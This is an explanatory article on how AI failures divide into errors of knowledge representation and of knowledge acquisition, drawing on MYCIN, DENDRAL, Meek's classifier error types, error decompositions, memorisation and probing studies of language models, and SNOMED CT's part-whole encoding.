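# Errors in Knowledge Representation and Errors in Knowledge Acquisition as Sources of AI Failure

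## What it means for a machine to represent and to acquire knowledge

In artificial intelligence (AI), knowledge representation is the choice of a form in which a machine holds information about the world. That form consists of the categories the machine distinguishes, the relations between them, and the notation for both. Knowledge acquisition is the process of filling the form with content. An engineer may interview an expert and enter what the expert knows, or a program may adjust itself to fit recorded examples. A representation error occurs when a system cannot express a distinction its task needs, and an acquisition error occurs when the system could have expressed the right content but never received it.

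MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise physicians on blood infections and meningitis, had no name for the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease. McCarthy (1984) notes in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense* that medicine came to understand the disease and its bacterium only after MYCIN was finished. The program returned "unrecognized response" when a user entered the name of a new bacterium. Better rules could not have helped a patient with the disease, because a rule cannot mention an organism that the program has no name for.

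Now suppose that the builders add the bacterium to MYCIN's list, but an expert mistakenly supplies a rule pairing it with an antibiotic that does not work. The program accepts the name, applies the rule correctly and recommends an ineffective drug. The patient is no better off, but someone can fix this error by correcting one rule, whereas the original program needed a larger vocabulary before anyone could write a rule for the bacterium.

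Real failures are seldom so easy to classify. McCarthy also describes a case in which a user tells MYCIN that a patient has the cholera bacterium in the intestines, and the program recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. MYCIN's vocabulary includes the bacterium, and the drug would presumably kill it, so no rule is plainly false. But the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the treatment ended, and MYCIN has no category for illness or death.

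### How a hand-built system works

MYCIN is an expert system, a program meant to give specialist advice in a narrow field. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, written by its builders, divides such a program into two main parts, a knowledge base that stores facts and rules about the subject and an inference engine, a separate program that applies them to a case. Most of MYCIN's knowledge took the form of if-then rules. *Knowledge Engineering*, by the same team, reprints one roughly as a user typed it. If the culture came from the blood, and the organism is gram-negative (it does not hold the dye in a standard laboratory test), rod-shaped and anaerobic, and it entered the body through the gastrointestinal tract, then there is strongly suggestive evidence that the organism is a bacteroides. The rule has a certainty of 0.9 on a scale that runs to 1.

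The engine mostly works backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it collects the rules whose conclusions concern identity and treats the conditions of each rule as new goals. If another rule can settle a condition, the engine tries that rule next. Otherwise, it prints a question for the physician. Given the rules "if A, then B" and "if B, then C", the engine starts from C, works back to B and then to A, and prints a question about A.

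Knowledge kept outside the program is easier to change. In the earliest version of DENDRAL, the Stanford group's older program for working out the structure of molecules, the fact that carbon has an atomic weight of 12 sat inside a function, and a programmer had to change the function whenever a new element or isotope turned up. Once such facts sat in tables, adding one was trivial. MYCIN separated knowledge from program so fully that its engine could be used in another field. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes PUFF, a program that interprets breathing tests. Its engineers took a version of MYCIN, removed the rules about infectious disease and put in 55 rules that they had worked out with a lung specialist over 100 cases. On 150 other cases, PUFF agreed with human diagnosis about 90 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and on how exactly the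 two had to match on severity. This agreement rate measures fidelity to expert opinion, which the engineers had set out to copy.

A rule can mention only what the system has categories for. These categories and the relations among them make up the system's ontology. McCarthy defines the term a little more narrowly, as the set of entities that a program's variables range over. MYCIN's ontology contains bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments. It contains no doctors or hospitals and, strictly, no patients. The program prompts for many facts about the patient, but no variable takes patients as its values, so MYCIN never compares the infections of two people. This choice of representation also limited how MYCIN could acquire knowledge. McCarthy observes that, because of it, modifying the program to learn from its own experience would be difficult.

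### How a learned system works

A learned system gets its content from examples. Domingos illustrates this with a spam filter in *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*. Someone must first decide how to represent each email to the program. Domingos uses a list of zeros and ones, x = (x₁, …, x_d), where x_j is 1 if the j-th word in the dictionary appears in the email. This input encoding discards word order, so no later stage can distinguish two emails that contain the same words in a different order.

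The designer also picks a model family, which Domingos calls the hypothesis space: the set of all functions the learner could end up with, whatever its data. A simple family is that of weighted sums. The filter computes

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

and marks the email as spam if the result is above zero. The weights w and the constant b are the parameters, the numbers that training sets. Each setting of them is one member of the family, and training cannot produce a function from outside it. No weighted sum, for instance, can flag exactly those emails that contain one of two given words but not both, although the encoding records the two words perfectly well.

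Training searches the family for parameters that score well on examples with known answers. A learner can score well by memorising those examples, so it must be tested on cases it has not seen. Such cases are plentiful, since a dictionary of 100,000 words allows 2^100,000 different inputs to the filter. Domingos also gives a smaller case, in which a million examples of a yes-or-no function of 100 yes-or-no variables leave 2^100 − 10^6 inputs without a known answer. Without further assumptions, no method predicts those answers better than a coin flip. Every learner therefore needs an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data.

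A neural network computes weighted sums in layers, applying a simple non-linear function to each sum and feeding the results into the next layer. Language models, which power chat assistants, are neural networks that work on text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number, and the network computes a probability for every token that might come next. Large models have many billions of parameters, which training adjusts to raise the probability of the tokens that came next in a vast body of writing. To produce text, the program picks a likely token, appends it and repeats the calculation. Developers then usually train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, but nobody enters rules like MYCIN's at any stage.

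### What a representation does

*What is a Knowledge Representation?* (Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits, 1993) gives the best-known account of what all such encodings are for. It was written about hand-built systems and distinguishes five roles.

A representation is, most fundamentally, a surrogate. A program that plans the assembly of a bicycle contains no wheels or chains, so it works with stand-ins for them and determines the consequences of actions without performing them. No stand-in matches a natural object in every respect, so Davis and colleagues conclude that any system that reasons about the natural world for long enough, and broadly enough, will reach false conclusions. Strict logic does not prevent this, since valid steps from a faulty description can still lead to a false conclusion. The argument seems right, but it applies equally to every system and so cannot explain why a particular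 one failed. To explain that, one has to ask whether the representation left out a detail that mattered to the task. Davis and colleagues accept this, and they see much of the art as finding a representation that keeps error small for the task.

A representation is also a set of ontological commitments, and this role matters most for the study of failure. Davis and colleagues compare the commitments to "a strong pair of glasses" that brings part of the world into focus and blurs the rest. Electrical engineers often treat a circuit as components joined by connections along which signals pass instantly, so a resistor is a single part with an input and an output. To analyze the electrodynamics, they have to treat the same resistor as an extended medium through which a wave travels at finite speed. A program that uses the component view has no way to represent that delay. Medical diagnostic programs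 differ in a similar way. MYCIN's rules link symptoms to diseases by separate associations, while INTERNIST matched the case against descriptions of typical diseases.

These commitments accumulate. INTERNIST's builders chose to work with typical cases, called frames, and then had to decide what the cases should be typical of. They chose diseases, sorted mainly by organ system, with headings such as liver disease and kidney disease. They then had to decide which conditions to count as diseases. Davis and colleagues mention alcoholism and chronic fatigue syndrome as difficult examples, which physicians themselves disagree about.

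The other roles concern use. A representation carries a partial theory of reasoning, which determines the conclusions a system may draw and suggests those it should draw. It also organises information for efficient computation and gives people a language in which to write knowledge down. An encoding can have the right content and still serve these roles badly. For example, "X₁ and X₂ and X₃ together imply X₄" is equivalent to "not X₁, or not X₂, or X₄, or not X₃", but only the implication hints at establishing X₁, X₂ and X₃ as a way to conclude X₄.

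### Two jobs, and how they merged

In the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, designing the representation and filling it were separate tasks. Feigenbaum lists acquiring knowledge, representing it and using it as distinct technical issues. An expert in a field such as medicine or chemistry worked with a "knowledge engineer", who knew the programming tools. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, the two began by naming the relevant concepts and spelling out the relations among them. They could then fill in the rules fairly quickly, and a long round of testing and correction followed. The MYCIN team thought the opening stage, in which the engineer helps the expert structure the subject, was the most difficult, but transferring the expert's knowledge to the program was also slow, a problem that became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

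The same distinction applied to repairs. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, MYCIN's builders list wrong or missing rules separately from a wrong or incomplete conceptual framework. They call the framework harder to fix because changing it substantially could mean rethinking every part of the system. They add that they were always tempted to add more rules first, and so would be slow to discover a fundamental fault.

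Representation and acquisition were never completely separate. Feigenbaum's knowledge engineer reworks the design when the growing body of knowledge strains it. Meta-DENDRAL, another Stanford program, learned automatically. It took measurements of known molecules and searched for rules about how molecules break apart in a mass spectrometer, and the rules it found were comparable in quality to the experts' own. But it searched only among the rules that DENDRAL's syntax allowed, so the machine acquired knowledge within a representation that people had already designed.

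Early neural networks had much the same limit. In the perceptron, a mid-twentieth-century design, people fixed the feature detectors by hand, and training adjusted only the connections after them. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams wrote in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1986) that where inputs connect directly to outputs, "the coding provided by the external world must suffice". *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), by the same three researchers, showed how training could form the features as well.

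Their networks have hidden units between input and output, whose correct states nobody specifies. Each unit j adds up the outputs y_i of the units that feed it, multiplied by the weights on the connections, x_j = Σ_i y_i w_ji, and passes the total through a smooth non-linear function. Training compares the network's outputs y with the desired outputs d, over all cases c and output units j:

E = ½ Σ_c Σ_j (y_j,c − d_j,c)²

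Applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the output layer gives the effect of each weight on this error. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that reduces the error, Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w, and the cycle repeats.

Rumelhart and colleagues tried this on two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. Each fact was a triple, such as a person, the relationship "has aunt" and the aunt, and the network had to supply the last term. The input encoding gave every person a separate unit, so nothing in it marked anyone as Italian or as a grandparent. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the 104 triples, the researchers inspected the weights. Of the six hidden units that received the encoding of the 24 people, one mainly separated English from Italian, another encoded the generation, and another the branch of the family. The network also completed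 the four remaining triples correctly. Four test cases are very few, and the weights are more persuasive evidence because they show what the two families share and therefore why a fact about one could carry over to the other. Having only six units for 24 people helped, because the network could not give each person a separate unit.

The same adjustments that stored the facts also formed the categories. No expert and engineer had agreed beforehand that nationality or generation mattered. A network therefore acquires part of its representation as it learns the facts.

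Training determines only part of the representation, however. People still choose the input encoding before training starts, such as one unit per person in the family network or tokens in a language model. They also choose the model family when they fix the number of units and layers and how these connect. Training forms the learned internal representation, the patterns of activity inside the network that come to stand for nationality or, in a language model, for whatever features of text help to predict the next token. If the encoding drops a distinction, later stages can only guess at it, and if the model family excludes one, more data will not restore it. A distinction can also be missing only from the learned internal representation, because training arrived at weights that do not capture it, even though the input carried it and other weights would have captured it. The network then has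 a poor representation because it failed to acquire a better one, a fault that the old division of labour between engineer and expert does not account for.

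## How the two kinds of error are defined and told apart

When "cannot express" and "never received" are defined only informally, it is hard to tell which kind of error a network has if its training led to a poor internal representation. *A Characterization of Prediction Errors* (Meek, 2016) gives exact definitions for one simple kind of learned system, a classifier, which assigns a label to each object. The paper deals with machine teaching, where a person builds a classifier by supplying labelled examples and features. Features are measurements that turn an object into numbers, such as whether an email contains a given word.

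### Four types of prediction error

Suppose a target function c* gives the right label for every object. The teacher supplies a training set T and a set of features F, and a learning algorithm uses them to return a classifier c. The learnable functions, which together form the model family, are those the algorithm would return, using F, for at least one training set. An object x is a prediction error if c(x) ≠ c*(x).

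A mislabeling error is a training example whose label differs from the one c* gives. A classifier that fits the example reproduces the mistake.

A representation error occurs when no function in the family the learner can choose from correctly labels every object in the training set. This can happen because two objects that need different labels have the same feature values, which Meek calls feature-blindness. It can also happen when the feature values differ but the family contains no suitable function.

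A learner error occurs when the algorithm could have learned a function that is right on every training example but returns one that isn't. The search may have missed a function that scores better on the loss, the algorithm's measure of fit. Meek calls this an optimisation error. In an objective error, every correct function scores worse on the loss than the one returned, so the algorithm did what its designer specified. The usual cause is regularisation, a penalty on large weights that designers add to help a classifier generalise.

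A boundary error occurs when the classifier mislabels an object x outside the training set T, but retraining with x and its correct label c*(x) added gives a classifier that is right on the whole enlarged set, T′ = T ∪ {(x, c*(x))}. Meek also uses T′ to test for representation and learner errors on objects outside T.

Whenever a classifier makes a mistake, at least one of these four errors is present. If the mistake is on an object in the training set T, there are three cases. If T contains a wrong label, there is a mislabeling error. If all the labels are right and some learnable function fits them, the algorithm failed to return such a function, which is a learner error. If all the labels are right but no learnable function fits them, there is a representation error. The remaining possibility is that the classifier is right on all of T and wrong on some object x outside it. In that case,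 x is added to T with its right label to form T′, and the classifier is retrained. If the new classifier fits T′, the mistake was a boundary error. If it does not, it makes a mistake on an object in its own training set, so the three cases above apply to T′.

The proof shows that an error of one of the four types exists, but not that it caused the mistake. If one remote example has a wrong label, the proof stops at "mislabeling error", even though the classifier may be failing elsewhere because it lacks a feature.

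In the two-way division between representation and acquisition, Meek's representation errors keep their name and the other three types count as acquisition errors. In a mislabeling error, the teacher supplied wrong content, like the expert who pairs a bacterium with an antibiotic that does not work. In a boundary error, nobody supplied the content. Learner errors are harder to classify as acquisition errors, since the training set contained the content but the algorithm did not learn it. They still count because the features and the family could have represented the right answer, so the fault lies in how the system acquired its content.

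### The exclusive-or example

Meek's example of an impoverished family is a linear classifier trying to learn exclusive or. This is the task at which the weighted-sum spam filter failed, flagging emails that contain one of two words but not both. If x₁ and x₂ record the two words as ones and zeros, the right label is 1 for (1,0) and (0,1), and 0 for (0,0) and (1,1). A linear classifier outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0, so to be right on all four it needs

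b ≤ 0, w₁ + b > 0, w₂ + b > 0, and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, or w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. Since b is at most zero, w₁ + w₂ + b must be positive, which contradicts the last condition. Every linear classifier therefore gets at least one of the four combinations wrong. The rule x₁ + x₂ > 0.5 gets three right and fails only on (1,1). More emails would not help, because they would only repeat the same four combinations.

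Early in training, the same filter can make mistakes that one more example corrects. Suppose it has seen only (0,0) with the label 0 and (1,0) with the label 1, and has learned the rule x₁ > 0.5. It gets (0,1) wrong. Adding that email with its correct label and retraining gives x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, which fits all three examples, so the mistake was a boundary error. The new rule gets (1,1) wrong, and adding that email does not help because no linear rule fits all four examples. This is a representation error. The filter was limited to linear rules from the start, but the limit had no effect until the examples included a combination that no linear rule fits.

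A third feature, the product x₁x₂, solves the problem. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ equals 1 for (1,0) and (0,1) and 0 for the other two, so the rule

x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ > 0.5

is right every time. The product carries no new information about the email, since anyone can compute it from x₁ and x₂, but it puts the information in a form that a weighted sum can use. An engineer could also have kept the two original features and switched to a richer family, such as a network with hidden units. If the filter recorded only the first word, however, (0,0) and (0,1) would have the same encoding, and no family could separate them.

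### A protocol for repairing a classifier

Meek turns the four types of error into a teaching protocol. The first step is to rule out learner errors by using a consistent learner, which fits the training set whenever any function in its family does. Logistic regression, which fits a weighted sum, is consistent if it has no penalty on the weights. Nearest neighbour, which gives a new object the label of the closest training example, is also consistent. Designers may still prefer an inconsistent learner because a penalty can improve generalisation. They can then check for learner errors by training at several penalty strengths.

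The teacher adds one labelled example at a time, and the program retrains, which removes any boundary error. If the classifier still gets a training example wrong, the program looks for an invalidation set, a smallest possible group of examples that the learner cannot fit all at once. The teacher checks the labels in this group and corrects any that are wrong, or adds a feature if all are right. This repeats until the classifier fits every training example, and then the teacher chooses another example.

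Applied to exclusive or, the protocol begins with no features, so the classifier can only give every email the same label. The teacher enters (0,0) with the label 0 and (1,0) with the label 1. Both labels are right, but the classifier cannot fit both, so the teacher adds x₁. The next email, (0,1), has a different label from (0,0) but the same value of x₁, so the teacher adds x₂. The teacher then enters (1,1). A linear rule can fit any three of the four emails but not all four, so the invalidation set contains all four. The teacher finds no wrong label and adds the product x₁x₂.

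Four is also the most emails the teacher could have had to inspect at that point. Meek proves that with a consistent linear learner and |F| features, an invalidation set has at most |F| + 2 examples, however large the training set. The proof relies on a theorem Kirchberger published in 1903. A flat boundary can separate two finite sets of points in d dimensions if, for every group of d + 2 of those points, some flat boundary separates the members of one set from those of the other.

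Meek calls the protocol idealised. The program can detect that a set of labels and features is inadequate, but the teacher has to think of the missing feature, choose which examples to add and decide when to stop.

### When a wrong label and a missing feature look the same

Someone who knows the target has to check the labels, because the training data alone doesn't show which kind of error occurred. Meek gives a case with two objects, one labelled 1 and the other 0, and a classifier with no feature that distinguishes them. The same training set could arise in two ways. The right label for both objects may be 1, and the teacher mislabelled the second, which is an acquisition error. Or both labels may be right, and the classifier lacks a feature that has the value 5 for one object and 7 for the other, which is a representation error.

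The knowledge needed to tell the two kinds of error apart is not always available. If two patients have identical records and physicians give them different diagnoses, one physician may be mistaken, or the record may omit something that both physicians saw. Meek notes that teachers may be unclear about the target.

### Dividing the error into amounts

Meek's types say what kind of fault is present but not how much of the total error it accounts for. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, divide the average error of a trained model into three amounts. Let E(f) be the expected loss of a function f on new data, and compare four functions:

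- f\* is the best possible way to predict the answer from the input x.
- f\*_F is the best function in the family F.
- f_n is the function in F that best fits the n training examples.
- f̃_n is the function the algorithm actually returns, having stopped once its fit was within some tolerance of the best.

The excess error is the gap between the last function and the first. Averaged over possible training sets, it is

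E(f̃_n) − E(f\*) = [E(f\*_F) − E(f\*)] + [E(f_n) − E(f\*_F)] + [E(f̃_n) − E(f_n)].

The first bracket is the approximation error, the extra error caused by restricting the search to F. It measures a representation error. The second is the estimation error, caused by having a finite sample, and the third is the optimisation error, caused by an imperfect search. Both are acquisition errors. In the spam example, if the four combinations are equally common and each mistake counts as 1, f\* makes no mistakes and the best linear rule misclassifies a quarter of emails. The approximation error is therefore 1/4, and adding the product feature reduces it to zero.

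A larger family of functions lowers the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error, because more functions fit the sample by accident. For weighted sums with d weights and n examples, Bottou and Bousquet give an upper limit on the estimation error that is proportional to √(d/n), so doubling the number of weights requires twice as many examples to keep the same limit. Repairing the representation can therefore create a shortage of data. When computing time is the limiting factor, a rough fit to many examples can do better than an exact fit to a few.

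The three terms leave out some faults. The benchmark f\* is the best function of the input as encoded. If the filter records only the first word, even f\* gets exclusive-or wrong half the time, and a linear rule does no worse. All three terms can then be zero even though the filter is no better than a coin flip. Bottou and Bousquet knowingly set aside the choice of features. The terms also omit the error caused by systematically wrong labels, because f\* then becomes the best predictor of the labels as recorded.

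Meek classifies errors caused by a penalty on weights as learner errors, because the family of functions still contains the one that fits. Bottou and Bousquet instead treat the strength of the penalty as another way of setting the size of the family, so a strong penalty adds to the approximation error.

| Fault | Type in Meek | Term in Bottou and Bousquet | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input lacks a needed feature | Representation | None | Representation |
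| The family lacks the needed function | Representation | Approximation | Representation |
| Examples carry wrong labels | Mislabeling | None | Acquisition |
| There are too few examples | Boundary | Estimation | Acquisition |
| The search stops short of the best fit | Learner (optimisation) | Optimisation | Acquisition |
| A penalty on weights excludes the right fit | Learner (objective) | Approximation | Depends on the definition |

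Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that if a family of functions is simple enough, theorems limit its estimation error whatever the data look like, provided that training and test cases come from the same source. No comparable theorem covers the approximation error. Whether a family contains a good function depends on the task, and the designer has to judge that from knowledge of the subject.

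### Learners that memorise

Nearest neighbour shows a weakness in the definition of a representation error. The method can fit any training set unless two objects with different labels have exactly the same features, so such a clash is the only representation error it can have. Suppose an email counts as spam when it contains an odd number of words from a list of 100. If a new email differs from a stored one by a single listed word, its correct label is the opposite, but nearest neighbour gives it the same label. Adding the new email to the training set fixes that mistake, so by definition it was a boundary error. The same is true of the next mistake, and there are 2^100 combinations of words. Replacing the 100 features with a single one, whether the count is odd, would remove all the mistakes. By this definition the mistakes come from a shortage of examples, even though the sensible fix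 is a better representation.

Large neural networks can memorise in much the same way. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the labels in a set of small photographs with random ones and trained standard networks on them. A version of the Inception network fitted every random label in training but scored 9.78 per cent on new images, which is chance level for ten categories. With the true labels and the same settings, it also fitted every training image but scored about 86 per cent on new ones. They also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can produce any labelling of n examples with d features each. For 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, that comes to about 123,000 parameters, compared with 1.6 million in the Inception network.

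For almost any training set, such a network's family includes a function that fits it, so Meek's test will almost never find a representation error. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) makes the general point that expressibility rules nothing out unless the class of functions is restricted. A task is expressible in a class if some function in the class is right on every input, and the class of all functions contains such a function for every task. Even when a task is expressible, training may not find the right function.

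*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that models of the GPT type can memorise at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. The estimate comes from training hundreds of language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, the largest of which could hold roughly 675 megabytes. Once the training text exceeded a model's capacity, the model began to retain less about particular texts and to generalise more. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that training may also reach only some of the functions that the architecture allows. If no training set would lead the algorithm to a certain function, that function is not learnable in Meek's sense, even if some setting of the weights computes it.

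Neither limit rescues the definition for the ordinary case, in which a network fits its training data and fails on new data. For that, the definition has to cover the learned internal representation as well as the family. Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, show how to do this for vision models. An encoder first learns from images without labels. Researchers then freeze it and train a probe, a simple weighted sum, to name the object in each image from the encoder's internal features. Dubois and colleagues divide the error of this combination into four parts:

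- Approximation error remains even with the best encoder and probe that the architecture allows.
- Usability error arises when the encoder's training leaves the categories in a form that a probe cannot separate.
- Probe generalisation error comes from having a limited number of labelled images.
- Encoder generalisation error comes from having a limited number of unlabelled images.

To estimate the approximation error, Dubois and colleagues trained the same architecture directly on labelled images and measured how well it fitted them. They then subtracted the approximation error from the probe's error on its training images to get the usability error. Across 169 encoders, approximation error was negligible. Usability error was once the largest part, but better training methods reduced it steadily between 2016 and 2019. By 2023, probe generalisation error was the largest.

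On this evidence, it is reasonable to say that a trained network has a representation error when its internal features represent a needed distinction poorly, even if different weights would have represented it well and an acquisition error during training was the cause. How poorly depends on the method used to read the features and on the number of labels. A more complex probe might recover a distinction that a weighted sum cannot. With all the labels available, the encoder SwAV supported 76 per cent accuracy and MSN 74 per cent, but with three labelled images per category, SwAV supported 37 per cent and MSN 63 per cent.

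### Knowledge that is present but unused

A classifier goes straight from features to a label. Systems that hold facts and draw conclusions from them can also make inference errors, in which they have the right knowledge in a usable form but still reach the wrong conclusion. This kind of error is easy to define in an expert system because the engine is separate from the knowledge base. If the knowledge base contains "if A, then B" and "if B, then C", and the engine is given A but stops at B, the fault is in the engine, since every rule is correct and no new rule or category is needed. Inference errors are harder to define in a language model, where the same weights store facts and apply them.

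*The Model Says Walk* (2026) asked seven language models whether someone who wants a car cleaned should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Six of the models preferred walking in all six phrasings of the question. The tests also varied the distance and compared the answers with those for a trip to a coffee shop. As the distance grew, the preference for walking fell in nearly the same way for both errands. The need to bring the car should have made the distance irrelevant, but it shifted the scores by a roughly constant amount.

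These models presumably have the information that a car must be at the car wash to be washed there. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, looked for that information inside two models. They took 100 existing test scenarios with an unstated requirement of this sort and paired each with a version in which the requirement no longer applied. They then trained probes on the models' internal activity to distinguish the two versions. The probes were right 94.5 per cent of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B.

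A probe can succeed by detecting something the model never uses, such as a difference in wording, so Li and colleagues also copied the internal state from a prompt that stated the requirement outright into a run where the requirement was implicit. This multiplied the odds of the right answer over the tempting one by about 600 in Qwen3-14B but changed almost nothing in GPT-OSS-20B. Li and colleagues take the GPT-OSS-20B result as a clear case of information that is present but does not reach the decision. The same result would also be expected if the probe had found a pattern with no role in the decision. The case for an inference error therefore seems stronger in Qwen3-14B, where the copied state had an effect.

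Correct answers can also be misleading. Seven of the 14 models that Li and colleagues tested tended to give the cautious answer even when the requirement no longer applied. A model with that habit would correctly choose to drive to the car wash without working out why driving was necessary.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, studied the problem through models' outputs. They broke each question into the facts it required, asked a model about each fact separately and then supplied the ones it lacked. On questions built from Wikidata, supplying these facts raised the share that the small model Qwen-3 1.7B answered correctly, with reasoning that used all the required facts, from 4.5 to 83.6 per cent. Most of its failures there were evidently acquisition errors. On programming tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini used all the required facts in about 77 per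 cent of cases, but it both used them all and produced a working program in only about 40 per cent. The gap suggests many inference errors, though some of those programs may have failed because the model lacked a fact that was not listed as required.

The boundary between the two kinds of error is not sharp, even in principle. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines retrieval as recalling information with little or no transformation, and reasoning as deriving it through steps such as comparison or calculation. It places them at opposite ends of a continuum because most tasks need both. The case for calling a failure an inference error is therefore strongest when the model can state every fact it needs and several steps separate those facts from the answer.

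### Errors in the goal

All these definitions take the target for granted. A classifier that reproduces c\* perfectly makes no errors, even if c\* is the wrong target. Chanda and Banerjee (2022), in *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures*, describe PredPol, a program that directs police patrols. It kept sending officers to neighbourhoods with many residents from racial minorities, whatever the true crime rate, because it learned from police reports, and more patrols led to more reports, which led to more patrols. How to classify this failure depends on what PredPol was meant to predict. If the target is where police will record crime, the predictions may be accurate and the fault lies in the goal. If the target is where crime occurs, the reports are wrong labels and PredPol has an acquisition error.

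### Sorting failures by stage

Chanda and Banerjee classify failures differently, by whether the fault lay in a system's input, processing or output, and whether someone left out a necessary step (an omission) or took a wrong one (a commission). They roughly associate omissions with flawed design and commissions with flawed implementation. The six combinations contain 28 factors, which they illustrate with reported cases, though they warn that the categories are not airtight.

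An omission in the input can be an error of representation, when the system lacks a whole channel of relevant information (a missing feature), or an error of acquisition, when its training data contains too few records of some group. Chanda and Banerjee count Amazon's experimental hiring tool as a case of too few records. The tool rated women's CVs lower, probably because the successful engineers it learned from were mostly men, and more varied records might have helped.

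Chanda and Banerjee classify the two Boeing 737 Max crashes as a commission error in the input, due to deficient hardware. The automatic control system pushed the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. The system's representation encoded a dangerously raised nose and a faulty sensor in the same way, so no amount of further data from that sensor could have separated them. Airspeed and altitude readings, which they mention as a possible remedy, might have done so. An engineer can use sorting by stage to identify which component to inspect, but not to determine whether it needs more data or a different design.

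The order in which possible errors are checked can also affect how a failure is classified. Chanda and Banerjee consider processing errors only after ruling out errors in the input. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, answered that a foot has two eyes and a blade of grass has one. They classify this as a gap in the input because hardly anyone writes down which things have no eyes, and they propose collecting such obvious truths for training. But GPT-3 may have had enough information about grass to rule out eyes and still continued the pattern of a conversation in which every answer was a number. That would be an inference error, and the answers alone cannot exclude it.

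## Errors of structure in hand-built knowledge

It is hard to tell why GPT-3 said a blade of grass has an eye, because nobody can simply read which facts its weights contain. In a hand-built system, engineers write the facts and rules themselves, so they can often trace a wrong conclusion to the statements behind it. How easily they can do this depends on how they represented the knowledge.

### Knowledge buried in procedures and rules

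The earliest version of DENDRAL stored atomic weights in a function called WEIGHT. Other parts of the program could call the function but not inspect it, so they could not list the elements it covered or find which element weighs 12. *Knowledge Engineering* recounts that DENDRAL had to run in 64K of working memory, and that its builders put in only the knowledge they expected it to need. New test cases often required something they had left out.

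The function could have held more weights, so each missing element was an acquisition error. The structural fault was that every repair required editing code, and that the code served only one purpose. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes the same limit in an ordinary payroll program. The program contains tax rules only in the form needed to calculate pay, so a programmer would have to recode them before it could give tax advice.

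The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation failed three times to automate the configuration of customers' orders, which involves checking that an order is complete and working out how the parts fit together. Bobrow and colleagues attributed these failures at least partly to standard programming methods, which made it hard to add knowledge or see how pieces of the program interacted. The fourth attempt, R1, used explicit rules. It grew from about 750 rules to about 3,500 and eventually configured more than 97 per cent of orders for VAX-11 computers, although it remained expensive to maintain.

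Rules can also leave out the knowledge that justifies them. William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, and in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983) he explains why they were poorly suited to it. One rule bars tetracycline for children under eight. The reason is that the drug binds to calcium in growing teeth and bones and can discolour the teeth, but the rule mentions only the drug and the age. A physician who knows the reason might accept stained teeth if a child had a deadly infection and no other drug would work. MYCIN would still rule the drug out, because its knowledge base does not record what the rule is meant to prevent.

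The order of a rule's conditions can also carry knowledge. Another of Clancey's examples, a rule about the likely causes of meningitis in alcoholics, lists the condition that the patient is over 17 before the condition that the patient is an alcoholic. MYCIN checks conditions in order, so it never asks whether a small child is an alcoholic. Swapping the two conditions would leave the rule logically equivalent, but the program would start asking that question. The rule does not record why its author chose the order, and Clancey reports that people other than the original authors found the rules difficult to modify.

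MYCIN had a related problem. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, experts sometimes needed to know how a new rule would affect the whole solution. MYCIN's builders had assumed that an expert could write a rule without learning how the inference engine would use it or how the program combined degrees of certainty. Clancey's remedy was a new program, NEOMYCIN, which kept diagnostic strategy separate from the medical facts. MYCIN's error here was in representation, because its experts knew the reasons for their rules but the rule format had no place to record those reasons.

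### "Kind of", "part of" and "instance of"

SNOMED CT is a clinical terminology that hospitals use to code diagnoses and procedures in electronic records. Its September 2023 US edition has 370,014 concepts, arranged in a hierarchy by "is a" links that connect narrower concepts to broader ones. A search for patients with a condition also returns patients with any condition below it in the hierarchy, so a wrong link can cause the search to return the wrong patients.

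Body parts make a hierarchy of diseases and procedures difficult to build. A disease of a heart valve is a kind of heart disease, and repairing the retina is a kind of eye operation. But amputating a finger is not a kind of hand amputation, even though the finger is part of the hand. A formal system has to encode this distinction, which physicians make without thinking.

SNOMED CT does so with three categories for each body structure, known as a structure-entire-part triple. As SNOMED International's *Anatomical Concept Model* explains, "entire heart" covers whole hearts and "heart part" covers anything that is a proper part of a heart. "Heart structure" covers both. Seyed, Rector and colleagues, in *Representation of Part-Whole Relationships in SNOMED CT*, show how this encoding lets a program handle parts using only "kind of" links. The program, called a classifier, works out the hierarchy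 from the definitions of the concepts. For myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle (the myocardium), it reasons as follows:

1. Carditis is an inflammation located in a heart structure.
2. Myocarditis is an inflammation located in a myocardium structure.
3. Every myocardium structure is a heart part, and every heart part is a heart structure.
4. Myocarditis is therefore an inflammation located in a heart structure, which makes it a kind of carditis.

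Pancarditis is defined using "entire heart" because it is inflammation of the whole heart. A myocardium structure is not a kind of entire heart, so the classifier correctly does not infer that myocarditis is a kind of pancarditis.

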